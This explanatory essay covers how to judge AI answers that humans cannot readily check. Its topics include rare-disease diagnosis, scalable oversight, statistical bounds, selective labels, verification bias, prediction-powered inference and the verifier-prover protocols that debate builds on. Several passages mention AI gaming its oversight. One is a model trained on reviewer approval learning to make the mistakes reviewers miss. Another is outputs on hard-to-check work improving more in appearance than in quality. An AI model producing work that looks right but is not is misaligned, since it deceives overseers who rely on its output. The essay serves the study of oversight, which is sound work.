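# When an AI's Value Lies in the Cases Humans Cannot Verify

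## Why the most useful answers can be the hardest to check

People increasingly ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems questions whose answers they cannot easily check. A system that only repeated what a specialist could already establish would save time but add little knowledge, so some of the value of these systems probably lies in answers their users cannot verify. However, developers mostly measure reliability on questions with known answers, which tend to be easier. Whether those measurements hold for harder questions is an open problem in several fields.

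In four uses of AI, the most useful answers can be the hardest to check. In rare-disease diagnosis, a model searches the genome and records of a patient whom specialists have failed to diagnose, and proposes a genetic cause. In mathematics, AI systems write proofs of statements that nobody had proved before, some of them too long for anyone to have read in full. In protein design, a model proposes a chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, for a molecule unlike any in nature. In software, AI agents write and change whole codebases. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article by Murray from the MIT Sloan business school, describes companies whose systems produce more code than any individual can audit, though the code often ships anyway.

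A case's *ground truth* is the correct answer that evaluators score an output against. An *independent check* tests an answer without relying on the AI that gave it, using, for example, a proof-checking program, a laboratory assay or the later course of an illness. A case is *easy to check* if a competent person can confirm the answer with reasonable effort when it arrives. It is *hard to check* if nobody can do so then, even if the truth may emerge later.

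Ground truth can depend partly on expert judgment. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study of 376 unsolved cases. The team counted a diagnosis only after experts had reviewed the evidence and classed the genetic variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant, and the clinical team had returned the result to the family. The laboratory test independently confirms that the variant exists, but the conclusion that it causes the disease still depends on experts' classification under a shared set of rules.

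The same study illustrates *calibration*, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated system is right on about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. On cases with known diagnoses, the model's confidence scores averaged 85.6 where it was consistently correct and 42.1 where it was wrong or gave no answer. The scores therefore helped reviewers decide where to look first, but they were not calibrated, so a score of 85 did not mean an 85% chance of being right.

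*Scalable oversight* refers to methods by which a weaker judge, the *overseer*, supervises a more capable system. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Many of the methods assume that judging is easier than doing. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave the example of a model that writes an entire codebase. People are poor at finding subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points to a faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, a programmer can confirm the bug fairly quickly. The programmer still doesn't know how many bugs the second model missed. Leike also noted that progress is hard to measure because a good test task must come from the real world, be too hard for people to judge unaided, and still have ground truth.

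### Four reasons a case resists checking

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the usual split between easy and hard verification to a split of birds into ravens and non-ravens. The objection is fair because different kinds of difficulty need different remedies. More money buys more reading time, for instance, but it does not create a standard where experts have none. Four reasons account for most of the difficulty in the uses above, and several can apply to the same case.

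**The answer exceeds the checker's skill.** Alan Beggs, who directs the rare-disease center behind the OpenAI study, points out that researchers cannot keep 8,000 diseases in their heads. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes tasks that lack explicit criteria but are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, from tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A larger panel of reviewers would help if their errors were random, but reviewers with a shared blind spot will approve the same mistakes however many of them there are. A model that developers train on their approval will tend to make the mistakes they miss.

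**The work is too long to read.** Suppose a document contains one false claim and a reviewer has time to check 20 claims at random. The reviewer will find the error half the time if the document has 40 claims, but only one time in twenty if it has 400. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) builds a general model of this effect. With a fixed checking budget, passing a partial check is weaker evidence of correctness the longer the work is, especially when errors are sparse. Long arguments are also harder to check because the verifier must follow a longer chain of steps that depend on one another, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes for mathematical solutions.

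In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. Checking one claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds. The team hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and four fifths of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Over four later rounds, they instead judged between the existing verdict and an AI verifier's evidence against it, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Much of the original shortfall therefore probably came from problems with searching and attention rather than understanding, though specialists who simply deferred to a good verifier would also have improved.

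Some answers can be checked only through laboratory work or after years of waiting. Even an expert can't be certain from a design alone that a new protein will fold and bind as intended; someone has to make it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a population.

**No accepted standard exists.** *NewsBench* (2026) asked experts whether claims in AI-written news reports were accurate, and their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts mostly saw the same facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. Vague standards also distort error counts. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written medical notes, reviewers confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses or measurements, which anyone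 can check against the transcript, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, which require a judgment about what the note should contain. The audit acknowledges that part of this difference comes from the review standard rather than the notes, so a low count of confirmed omissions is weak evidence that omissions are rare.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

How hard a problem is to solve doesn't determine how hard its answer is to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a good deal of trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A sudoku is also harder to solve than to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts frontier research and product strategy among the tasks that are hard both to do and to check, where an AI agent cannot test its way to a correct answer and a person must both specify the work and verify it. A novel algorithm with a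 good test suite is hard to find but easy to check.

The distinction matters for what AI learns to do well. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
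- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy similarly argues that models improve rapidly at tasks with an automatic reward, while progress on other tasks depends on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over.

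Wei's "law" is less firmly established than the name suggests. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without most of the properties that make a task easy to verify would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks on which the law could fail. The training mechanism is a better argument, and it supports the modest conclusion that AI does well on checkable tasks partly because they are checkable, so one should not assume it does as well on other tasks.

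Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI outputs on hard-to-check work were improving faster in appearance than in quality. This is based on one person's experience, mainly with two Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. The author expected much of the problem to shrink within a year, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and automatic tests do not help.

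Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the imbalance into an economic quantity, the *measurability gap*. They imagine all tasks in an economy laid out on a line. The first share, *m_A*, covers tasks that an AI agent can do for less than the human wage. The second, *m_H*, covers tasks whose results people can verify within the budget that the task justifies. The gap is the difference:

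Δm = m_A − m_H

In their model, checking costs more the longer the truth takes to appear, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture investment. It costs less as the checker gains experience, unless the checker's wage rises faster. They argue that the gap is widening because computing power grows and human time does not. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) reaches a similar view of scientific publishing, since improving a generator once yields many more plausible papers, while someone must still apply a better verifier to each paper in turn.

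The gap is the share of tasks agents can do minus the share people can affordably verify, so it can understate the share that agents can do but people can't affordably check. If agents can do 60% of tasks and people can verify 50%, the gap is 10 points. But if only 30% of tasks are in both groups, agents can do another 30% that people can't affordably check. Catalini and colleagues track the overlap separately as the "verifiable share", which is more informative for anyone worried about unchecked output.

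### A worked example

Suppose an organization has 1,000 cases. On the 900 that are easy to check, the AI is right 97% of the time and people 96%. On the other 100, people are right 10% of the time. Nobody knows the AI's accuracy on those, so the table uses an assumed figure of 60%.

| | Cases | People right | AI right | Right answers the AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 900 | 864 | 873 | 9 |
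| Hard to check | 100 | 10 | 60 | 50 |

About 85% of the added right answers (50 of 59) come from the hard cases, the tenth where the AI's accuracy is a guess. These cases supply most of the added right answers as long as the AI's accuracy on them exceeds 19%, so the pattern does not depend much on the guess.

More right answers do not by themselves make it wise to act. Let acting on a right answer bring a benefit *b* and acting on a wrong one cost *c*, and let doing nothing count as zero. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected gain from acting is

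p·b − (1 − p)·c

which is positive when *p* exceeds **c/(b + c)**. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 2, the break-even accuracy is 2/3. An AI with 60% accuracy on the hard cases falls short of it. Acting on all 100 answers brings 60 and costs 80, a net loss of 20, although the AI found six times as many right answers as people did. Anywhere between 19% and 67%, the hard cases provide most of the additional right answers and acting on them unchecked does harm.

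The formula is an old one in medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate Pauker and Kassirer's rule for when to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis. Treatment is justified if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. With B = 1 and H = 2, the threshold is again 2/3. For cases where the harms are hard to put in numbers, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, start from the probability and work out how the harms must compare. At a probability of 60%, acting makes sense only if wrongly holding back is at least two thirds as harmful as wrongly acting. In the example it is half as harmful, so acting is not justified.

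Average accuracy can obscure which answers are usable. If the AI were 90% accurate on 50 of the hard cases and 30% accurate on the other 50, its average would still be 60%, but acting only on the first 50 would gain 35. Identifying those cases requires confidence scores that stay informative on hard cases, and testing the scores requires ground truth on hard cases, which is scarce.

A user also can't simply tell the AI the threshold and leave the choice to it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 2/3, as above. (The paper pairs a penalty of 2 with a threshold of 0.75, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives a penalty of 3 there.) Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the idea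 on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than a percentage point. Large commercial models did respond to the threshold in an earlier case study that Moon cites, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

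### Is that really where the value lies?

The example's conclusion follows from its setup, which counts right answers and ignores time. Much of the benefit people get from AI is speed on work they could check or do themselves. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted systems mostly produced output a person can verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

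A small change to the example can make the AI's lead over people worth more on the easy cases than on the hard ones. Under the assumption most favorable to the hard cases, a free and perfect independent check keeps anyone from acting on a wrong answer, and the AI's lead there is worth 50. On the easy cases, where both the AI and people act on all their answers, its lead is worth 27, because it is right slightly more often and each avoided mistake saves 2. If handing over an easy case also saves time worth 0.03 of a right answer, that adds another 27 over 900 cases, for a total of 54. The claim that AI's value lies mainly in what people cannot verify is therefore false as a general statement, though it is plausible for particular uses. Rare diagnosis is a good candidate, since specialists had already worked through those cases without finding an answer.

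People can learn that an answer was valuable even if nobody could check it when it was given. A laboratory may confirm a diagnosis months later, and software runs or fails in use. People can also tell that a set of answers is valuable overall before they can vouch for any single one. In the OpenAI study, physicians eventually confirmed diagnoses in 18 of the 376 cases, a *yield* (the share of attempted cases that end in a confirmed success) of 4.8%. The search was therefore worth something to those families. The yield does not measure the accuracy of the model's proposals, and the researchers did not measure how much work the false leads caused.

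The reply also fails in some cases. Bowkis and colleagues grant that in most fields, later research or real-world behavior exposes the errors that reviewers miss. They worry about judgments of whether an advanced AI system is safe to release, where the event that reveals a mistake could itself be the catastrophe. And where experts share no standard, there may be no later result that could confirm a claim that the AI outperforms people.

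## What accuracy on checkable cases can say about the rest

The worked example assumed 60% accuracy on the hard cases. Without that assumption, we know only that the AI got 873 of the 900 easy cases right. Statisticians treat the results of the other 100 cases as missing data, and their methods differ mainly in how much they assume about those results.

### Bounds that assume nothing

Overall accuracy is an average over the two groups, weighted by their size:

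P(right) = 0.9 × P(right | easy) + 0.1 × P(right | hard)

Checking shows that the AI is right on 97% of the easy cases. Its accuracy on the hard cases, which make up 10% of the total, could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its overall accuracy lies between 87.3% and 97.3%. Statisticians call these limits *worst-case bounds*. The economist Charles Manski (2026) shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the width of such a range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which here is 10 percentage points.

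The decision at issue concerns only the 100 hard cases, so a floor of 87.3% is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose, as before, that a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 2. The net value of acting on all 100 could then be anywhere from −200, if every answer is wrong, to +100, if every answer is right. Accuracy on the easy cases is therefore not enough to decide even whether to act on the hard ones.

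Checking another 9,000 easy cases would reduce sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having a small sample, but it would not establish how accurate the AI is on cases humans cannot check. Economists call this an identification problem, and it would persist even with unlimited data of the same kind.

Worst-case bounds have never been popular. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar approach to survey nonresponse in 1954, but that Cochran later considered the resulting errors too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also says Cochran gave up on such bounds because they were often so wide. Researchers more often assume that data are *missing at random*, meaning that whether an answer is missing has nothing to do with whether it is right. This would put accuracy on the hard cases at 97% and the net value of acting on them at +91.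 Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside randomized experiments. It is especially doubtful here, since people left these cases unchecked because they were difficult, and cases that are difficult for people are probably often difficult for the AI too.

A weaker assumption is that the AI is no more accurate on hard cases than on easy ones. This is easy to believe, but it only lowers the top of the range from +100 to +91. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a pattern Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility."

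Some modest assumptions narrow the range a lot. In one of Manski's examples, incomplete records from three doctors put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. An organization could do the same with AI answers if it randomly assigned cases to several review teams and each team managed to check a different portion.

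When the range includes both gains and losses, Manski favors *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. Acting on all 100 hard cases risks a regret of 200, while acting on none risks 100, so not acting is the better of the two. Acting on a random third is better still, because it risks a regret of about 67 whether the answers are all wrong or all right. People could also start to learn from the results how accurate the AI is.

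### Making easy cases stand in for hard ones

Some easy cases may resemble the hard ones. Reweighting uses this resemblance by counting a checked case more heavily if many unchecked cases look like it.

Suppose the 900 easy cases consist of 800 routine ones, of which the AI got 788 right (98.5%), and 100 complex ones, of which it got 85 right. The 100 hard cases consist of 20 routine and 80 complex ones. Each routine easy case then stands in for 20/800 = 0.025 hard cases, and each complex one for 80/100 = 0.8. The estimated number of right answers among the hard cases is

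788 × 0.025 + 85 × 0.8 = 19.7 + 68 = 87.7

This is well below the 97% that missing at random implies, though still high enough to justify acting.

The estimate depends on two conditions. First, cases with the same recorded features must be equally likely to have right answers whether or not anyone checked them. This fails if reviewers set aside complex cases that looked odd in a way nobody recorded. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being checked, a condition called *overlap*. Suppose 60 of the 80 complex hard cases involve a gene that appears in none of the checked cases, so their weight would be 60 divided by zero. Reweighting still predicts 36.7 right answers among the other 40 hard cases, but the 60 could add anywhere from 0 to 60 more. Accuracy on the hard cases then lies between 36.7% and 96.7%, and the net value of acting between about −90 and +90.

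A statistical model could give an estimate for the 60 cases only by extrapolating from cases unlike them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, make this point about decisions in which experts always choose the same way for some kinds of people, so that certain outcomes are never recorded. They propose using the experts' verdict in place of the missing outcome wherever experts nearly always agree, assuming that consistent experts are usually right. They tested this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. The county learns what later happened only if a call worker decides to investigate. The change made little difference to measured performance on these records, partly because workers confidently dismissed few calls. The method suits cases that experts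 find obvious, but it does not help where experts agree only because they all make the same mistake, or where they have no answer.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same two conditions to obtain exact estimates of how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. When decision makers may have relied on information missing from the records, it gives ranges instead, and only for certain ways of scoring errors.

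### When people decide which outcomes exist

The hotline is an example of the *selective labels problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), in which a human decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether the defendant commits another crime, but if the judge orders detention, nobody learns what would have happened.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers approved an application that the AI would have refused. But there were no such records for applications that the officers refused and the AI would have approved, because no loan was made. The company therefore could not measure whether the AI was better at finding good borrowers whom people overlooked.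 The same can happen with hard cases in science. If a laboratory tests only the AI proposals that its experts find plausible, it will never learn how often the AI was right and the experts were wrong.

Lakkaraju and colleagues devised a partial remedy called *contraction*, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The analyst then removes the defendants the model rates riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compares how often the remaining defendants reoffended with how often those released by the stricter judge did. The comparison is fair if the judges received similar cases. The method works only for a model at least as strict as the most lenient judge, because no outcomes are recorded for defendants whom every judge would have detained.

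D'Amour's article explains a newer framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues that can measure exactly how AI advice changes the quality of decisions in a randomized trial where some officers see the advice and others don't, even though many outcomes are missing. For an AI deciding alone, the framework can give only a range for its performance. With a single group of human decision makers for comparison, the width of that range is proportional to the share of cases that the AI would approve and people refused. Adding a second group with different habits can narrow the range, because each group's decisions reveal some outcomes that the other's do not.

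Selection can also reverse a model's ranking of cases. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Confirming the diagnosis takes an invasive test, catheterization, which doctors order for few patients. The team trained three models on catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among such patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Among patients who had no cardiac testing, the same models had AUCs of only 0.381 to 0.478 for predicting major cardiovascular events within 30 days, worse than guessing.

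Their explanation involves disease that doesn't show up on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 100 of them have such a disease. Doctors also see symptoms and blood tests, which lead them to catheterize 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Half of the catheterized patients are ill, compared with 10 of the other 820, or about 1%. A model trained only on the catheterized patients would learn that a normal ECG signals high risk.

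In the team's simulations, reweighting by the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal. Reweighting by the true chance of being tested did, but this required information the model never saw. The evidence from real patients is less direct, because the outcome measured was different in the two groups and a cardiovascular event can have causes other than a missed syndrome. A further comparison used the same untested patients and the same outcome throughout. Models trained on three categories of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. This fits the explanation well, and it shows that a model with a good score on checked cases may not rank unchecked cases even roughly correctly.

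### When the AI's own answer decides what gets checked

People often check only what an AI flags. For example, they investigate the bugs it reports but not the files it passes as clean. This leads to *verification bias*, an error in measured accuracy that arises when checked cases differ from unchecked ones. Diagnostic medicine has long dealt with this problem.

Suppose an AI screens 1,000 patients for a disease:

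| | AI says ill | AI says healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Checked with a definitive test | 100 | 90 |
| Ill among those checked | 80 | 9 |
| Estimated ill in the whole group | 80 | 90 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the AI catches. Among checked patients, it is 80/(80 + 9), or 90%. But doctors checked only a tenth of the patients whom the AI called healthy, so they found only a fraction of the cases it missed. The Begg-Greenes correction (1983) applies the rate of illness among checked patients to unchecked patients with the same test result. Of the 90 checked patients whom the AI called healthy, nine were ill, or 10%, which implies 90 ill patients among all 900 it called healthy. The corrected sensitivity is 80/(80 + 90), or 47%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend the method to patients who take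 several screening tests.

The bias makes the AI's *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, look worse than it is. Specificity is 81/101, or 80%, among checked patients and 810/830, or 98%, after correction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states as a general rule that studies checking mainly positive results overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity.

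The correction assumes that, among patients with the same AI result, those who are ill are as likely to be checked as those who are not, so the 90 checked negatives must be typical of all 900. If doctors instead checked the patients who looked sickest, and only 5% of the 810 unchecked patients were ill, sensitivity would be about 62%. With no assumption at all, it could be anywhere from 9%, if all 810 were ill, to 90%, if none were. The uncorrected figure of 90% is therefore the best possible case.

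Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure can rest on very few patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns about studies with few false negatives, meaning ill patients whom the test missed. If the 90 checked negatives had included no ill patients, the corrected sensitivity would have been 100%. One ill patient would have lowered it to 89%, and two to 80%. A single ill patient moves the estimate by around ten points because each checked negative represents ten patients who tested negative.

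Researchers have often overlooked this problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews. One found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and the other found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. These figures are old and describe conventional tests, but an organization that checks only what its AI flags uses the same design. It will learn how many of the flags are right, but not how much the AI misses.

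### Getting answers for the hard cases

The alternative to inferring accuracy on hard cases is to obtain ground truth for some of them.

Waiting for outcomes takes little work, but the outcome may take years to arrive and may be a weaker standard than a definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of the PIOPED study of blood clots in the lung, which included 131 patients with normal or nearly normal lung scans. Only 57 of them had angiography, the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up that showed no sign of a clot. If some clots caused no trouble and went unnoticed, the study would have counted wrong scan results as correct. Acting on an answer can also change the outcome. If doctors treat a suspected disease and the patient recovers, they may not learn whether the patient had it.

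**Back-testing** applies the AI to old cases whose answers are now known. It is fast and cheap, and its cases may be harder than those of an ordinary benchmark. D'Amour points out that this is possible for an AI working alone, which can be rerun on any recorded case, but not for a person, who can't decide the same case afresh with and without help. A language model may have seen the answer to an old case during training, so a fair test uses cases solved after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end. If the model can search the web, it must also be prevented from looking up the answer. Even then, back-testing has its own selective labels problem, because it covers only cases that somebody managed to solve, and these are probably easier on average than the ones that remain unsolved.

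**Auditing a random sample** means paying for a definitive test on randomly chosen hard cases. Only this method of the three avoids selection bias by design, because chance alone determines which cases the auditors check. It requires a definitive test and can be expensive, so the sample size matters.

If an audit of *n* random cases finds no errors, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the true error rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit is the error rate *e* at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − e)ⁿ, is 5%. An audit of 30 cases without an error is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 cases without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

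Whether 30 cases are enough depends on the stakes. In the running example, acting on the AI's answers is worthwhile if its accuracy exceeds 67%, and an audit of 30 cases without errors supports an accuracy of at least about 90%. If a wrong answer did 99 times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 99%, and the auditors would need about 300 cases without errors. Audits are also less informative when the AI's accuracy is close to the threshold. If 18 of the 30 answers were right, the estimate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Distinguishing 60% from 67% would take roughly 200 cases from a large pool.

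The sample must come from the hard cases, because thirty cases drawn at random from all 1,000 would include only about three hard ones. The audit can also have missing results of its own. If the definitive test were inconclusive for 5 of the 30 cases, leaving them out would amount to assuming that they resemble the other 25, though they may well be the hardest. Counting all 5 as right and then all 5 as wrong gives worst-case bounds about 17 percentage points apart.

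### Making a few expert checks go further

An organization with little money for experts might let another AI grade most of the answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a way to combine many cheap grades with a few expert ones without trusting the cheap grades. The estimate starts with the average grade on a large pool of *N* answers and subtracts the grader's average error, which comes from *n* answers that experts also checked:

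estimate = (average grade over N) − (average of grade minus truth over n)

Suppose an AI grader approves 90% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 similar answers, it approves 92% and experts approve 80%. The grader's approval rate is 12 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 78%. Subtraction completely removes a constant error of any size, so the margin of error depends mainly on how consistent the grader's errors are. If the grader and the experts disagree on 28 of the 200 answers, the margin is about 4.9 points, compared with 5.5 from the 200 expert checks alone. This modest but useful gain makes the estimate about as precise as one from 250 expert checks.

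The number of labels saved varied across the applications that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried. One used structure predictions by the AI system AlphaFold to test whether certain chemical modifications of proteins occur more often in regions without a fixed shape. The combined method needed 316 expert-quality labels to establish the link, while the conventional method needed 799. In a study of gene activity, the combined method needed 764 labels and the conventional one needed 900. Treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the correct value in every application.

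A poor grader can make the basic version less precise than expert checks alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a refinement that multiplies the grades by an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 gives the basic version, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. With a suitable weight, the estimate's variance is no higher than with expert checks alone.

The method still needs ground truth on hard cases. In its basic form, it requires the expert-checked answers to come from the same population as the unchecked ones. Suppose experts could check only easy cases, where the grader's approval rate is 2 percentage points too high. If the grader approved 90% of the hard answers, the method would estimate their accuracy at 88% with a narrow margin of error, even if the grader had missed most of the errors and the true figure were 60%. A larger pool of graded answers would narrow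 the margin without improving the estimate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to two situations in which the populations differ. In the first, the mix of cases changes in a known way, and reweighting corrects for it if the same overlap condition holds. In the second, only the frequency of each true category changes. They used this version to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. Applying it to AI answers would require the grader to miss errors at the same rate on hard and easy cases. That seems unlikely, since an error on a hard case is probably harder to notice.

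The experts' checks must also be right. If the experts and the grader approve the same wrong answers, their grades will agree and the method will not detect the errors.

### When each expert can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can give the right answer, but many can rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient yet be sure that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial judgments.

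Each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field, and exactly one is right. The organizers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the right answer, while a no rules out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is picked at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

Now consider the questions where the specialist said no, and let *q* be the share of them on which the AI's answer is not the one the specialist ruled out. If the AI is right, which happens with probability *A*, its answer always survives. If it is wrong, the specialist rules out exactly that answer with probability 1/(K − 1), so it survives with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Together these give

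q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for the accuracy gives

**A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)**

Suppose each question has four options and a check rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. An AI's answer survives if it isn't the option ruled out. If 90% of its answers survive, the AI is right on 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the questions. Random guesses would survive 75% of the time but be right only 25% of the time, so the survival rate overstates how often an AI is right.

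A label that rules out one answer carries less information than one that gives the right answer, so the method needs more labels. With K options and a system of accuracy A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A of these weaker labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about 4 with four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 with sixteen options and an accuracy of 20%. The method needs the most labels when a weak system answers questions with many options, which is probably common among hard cases.

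Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on standard multiple-choice exams, using two small OpenAI models. The team generated the "ruled out" labels from the known answers, without specialists, which let them compare the estimates with accuracy on the full exam. The table gives averages over three runs, with the estimated standard deviation within a run in brackets. The samples contained 300 labels of each kind, or 120 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

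| Exam | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Estimate from ordinary labels (%) | Estimate from as many "ruled out" labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) |
| MATH, answer only | 44.2 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) |
| MATH, with reasoning | 83.9 | 84.9 (2.1) | 80.4 (5.0) |

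The estimates from the weaker labels were within about four points of the full-exam figure, but individual runs varied much more than with ordinary labels. Combining the estimates from both kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise one, reduced the variation. In the sixteen-option test, the AI had to name a company's industry from Japanese financial reports. Its estimated accuracy was 19% with ordinary labels and 11% with fifteen times as many "ruled out" labels. The second estimate had a standard deviation of 16 points, which makes it too imprecise to be of much use.

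The team also used the estimates to guide two programs that automatically design AI agents. The resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on three test sets. For each program, the team tried both the corrected accuracy and the raw survival rate as the guide and reported whichever worked better. This may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

These experiments confirm the algebra and show how much the estimates vary, but because the labels came from answer keys, they don't show that real specialists can rule answers out reliably. The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. With four options and a true accuracy of 70%, if 5% of the "ruled out" answers were in fact correct, the survival rate would fall from 90% to 87% and the estimated accuracy from 70% to 61%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and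 they point to existing variants of the method that could handle these problems.

The method also covers only cases that are hard for any one person but not for the group, because if every specialist could reliably say yes or no for their own field, asking all of them would reveal the right answer. Its advantage is that it needs only one specialist per question. It also works only if the right answer is among the options. If a patient had a disease outside all the fields, every specialist would correctly say no and every answer the AI could choose would be wrong, yet the formula would give the AI an accuracy of 1/K on such patients.

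## Theory of checking work one could not do: proof protocols and debate

Statistical methods estimate how often an AI is right across many cases. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, offers a way to check a single answer. The AI must accompany its answer with evidence that a much weaker checker can test.

The simplest evidence of this kind is a *certificate*, which is information that makes an answer quick to confirm. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime. Researchers call whoever supplies the evidence the *prover* and whoever tests it the *verifier*. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it found the factors. But many claims have no obvious short certificate. Whether a program never crashes depends on every possible input, and whether White can force a win from a chess position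 depends on every possible reply by Black.

### Random challenges

Some of these claims become checkable if the verifier can ask questions. Suppose a prover says that two networks, each with 1,000 numbered points joined by lines, differ in structure, so that no renumbering of the points would turn one into the other. Trying every renumbering is hopeless, but the verifier can do the following:

1. Secretly toss a coin to pick one of the two networks.
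2. Renumber its points at random and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which network it came from.

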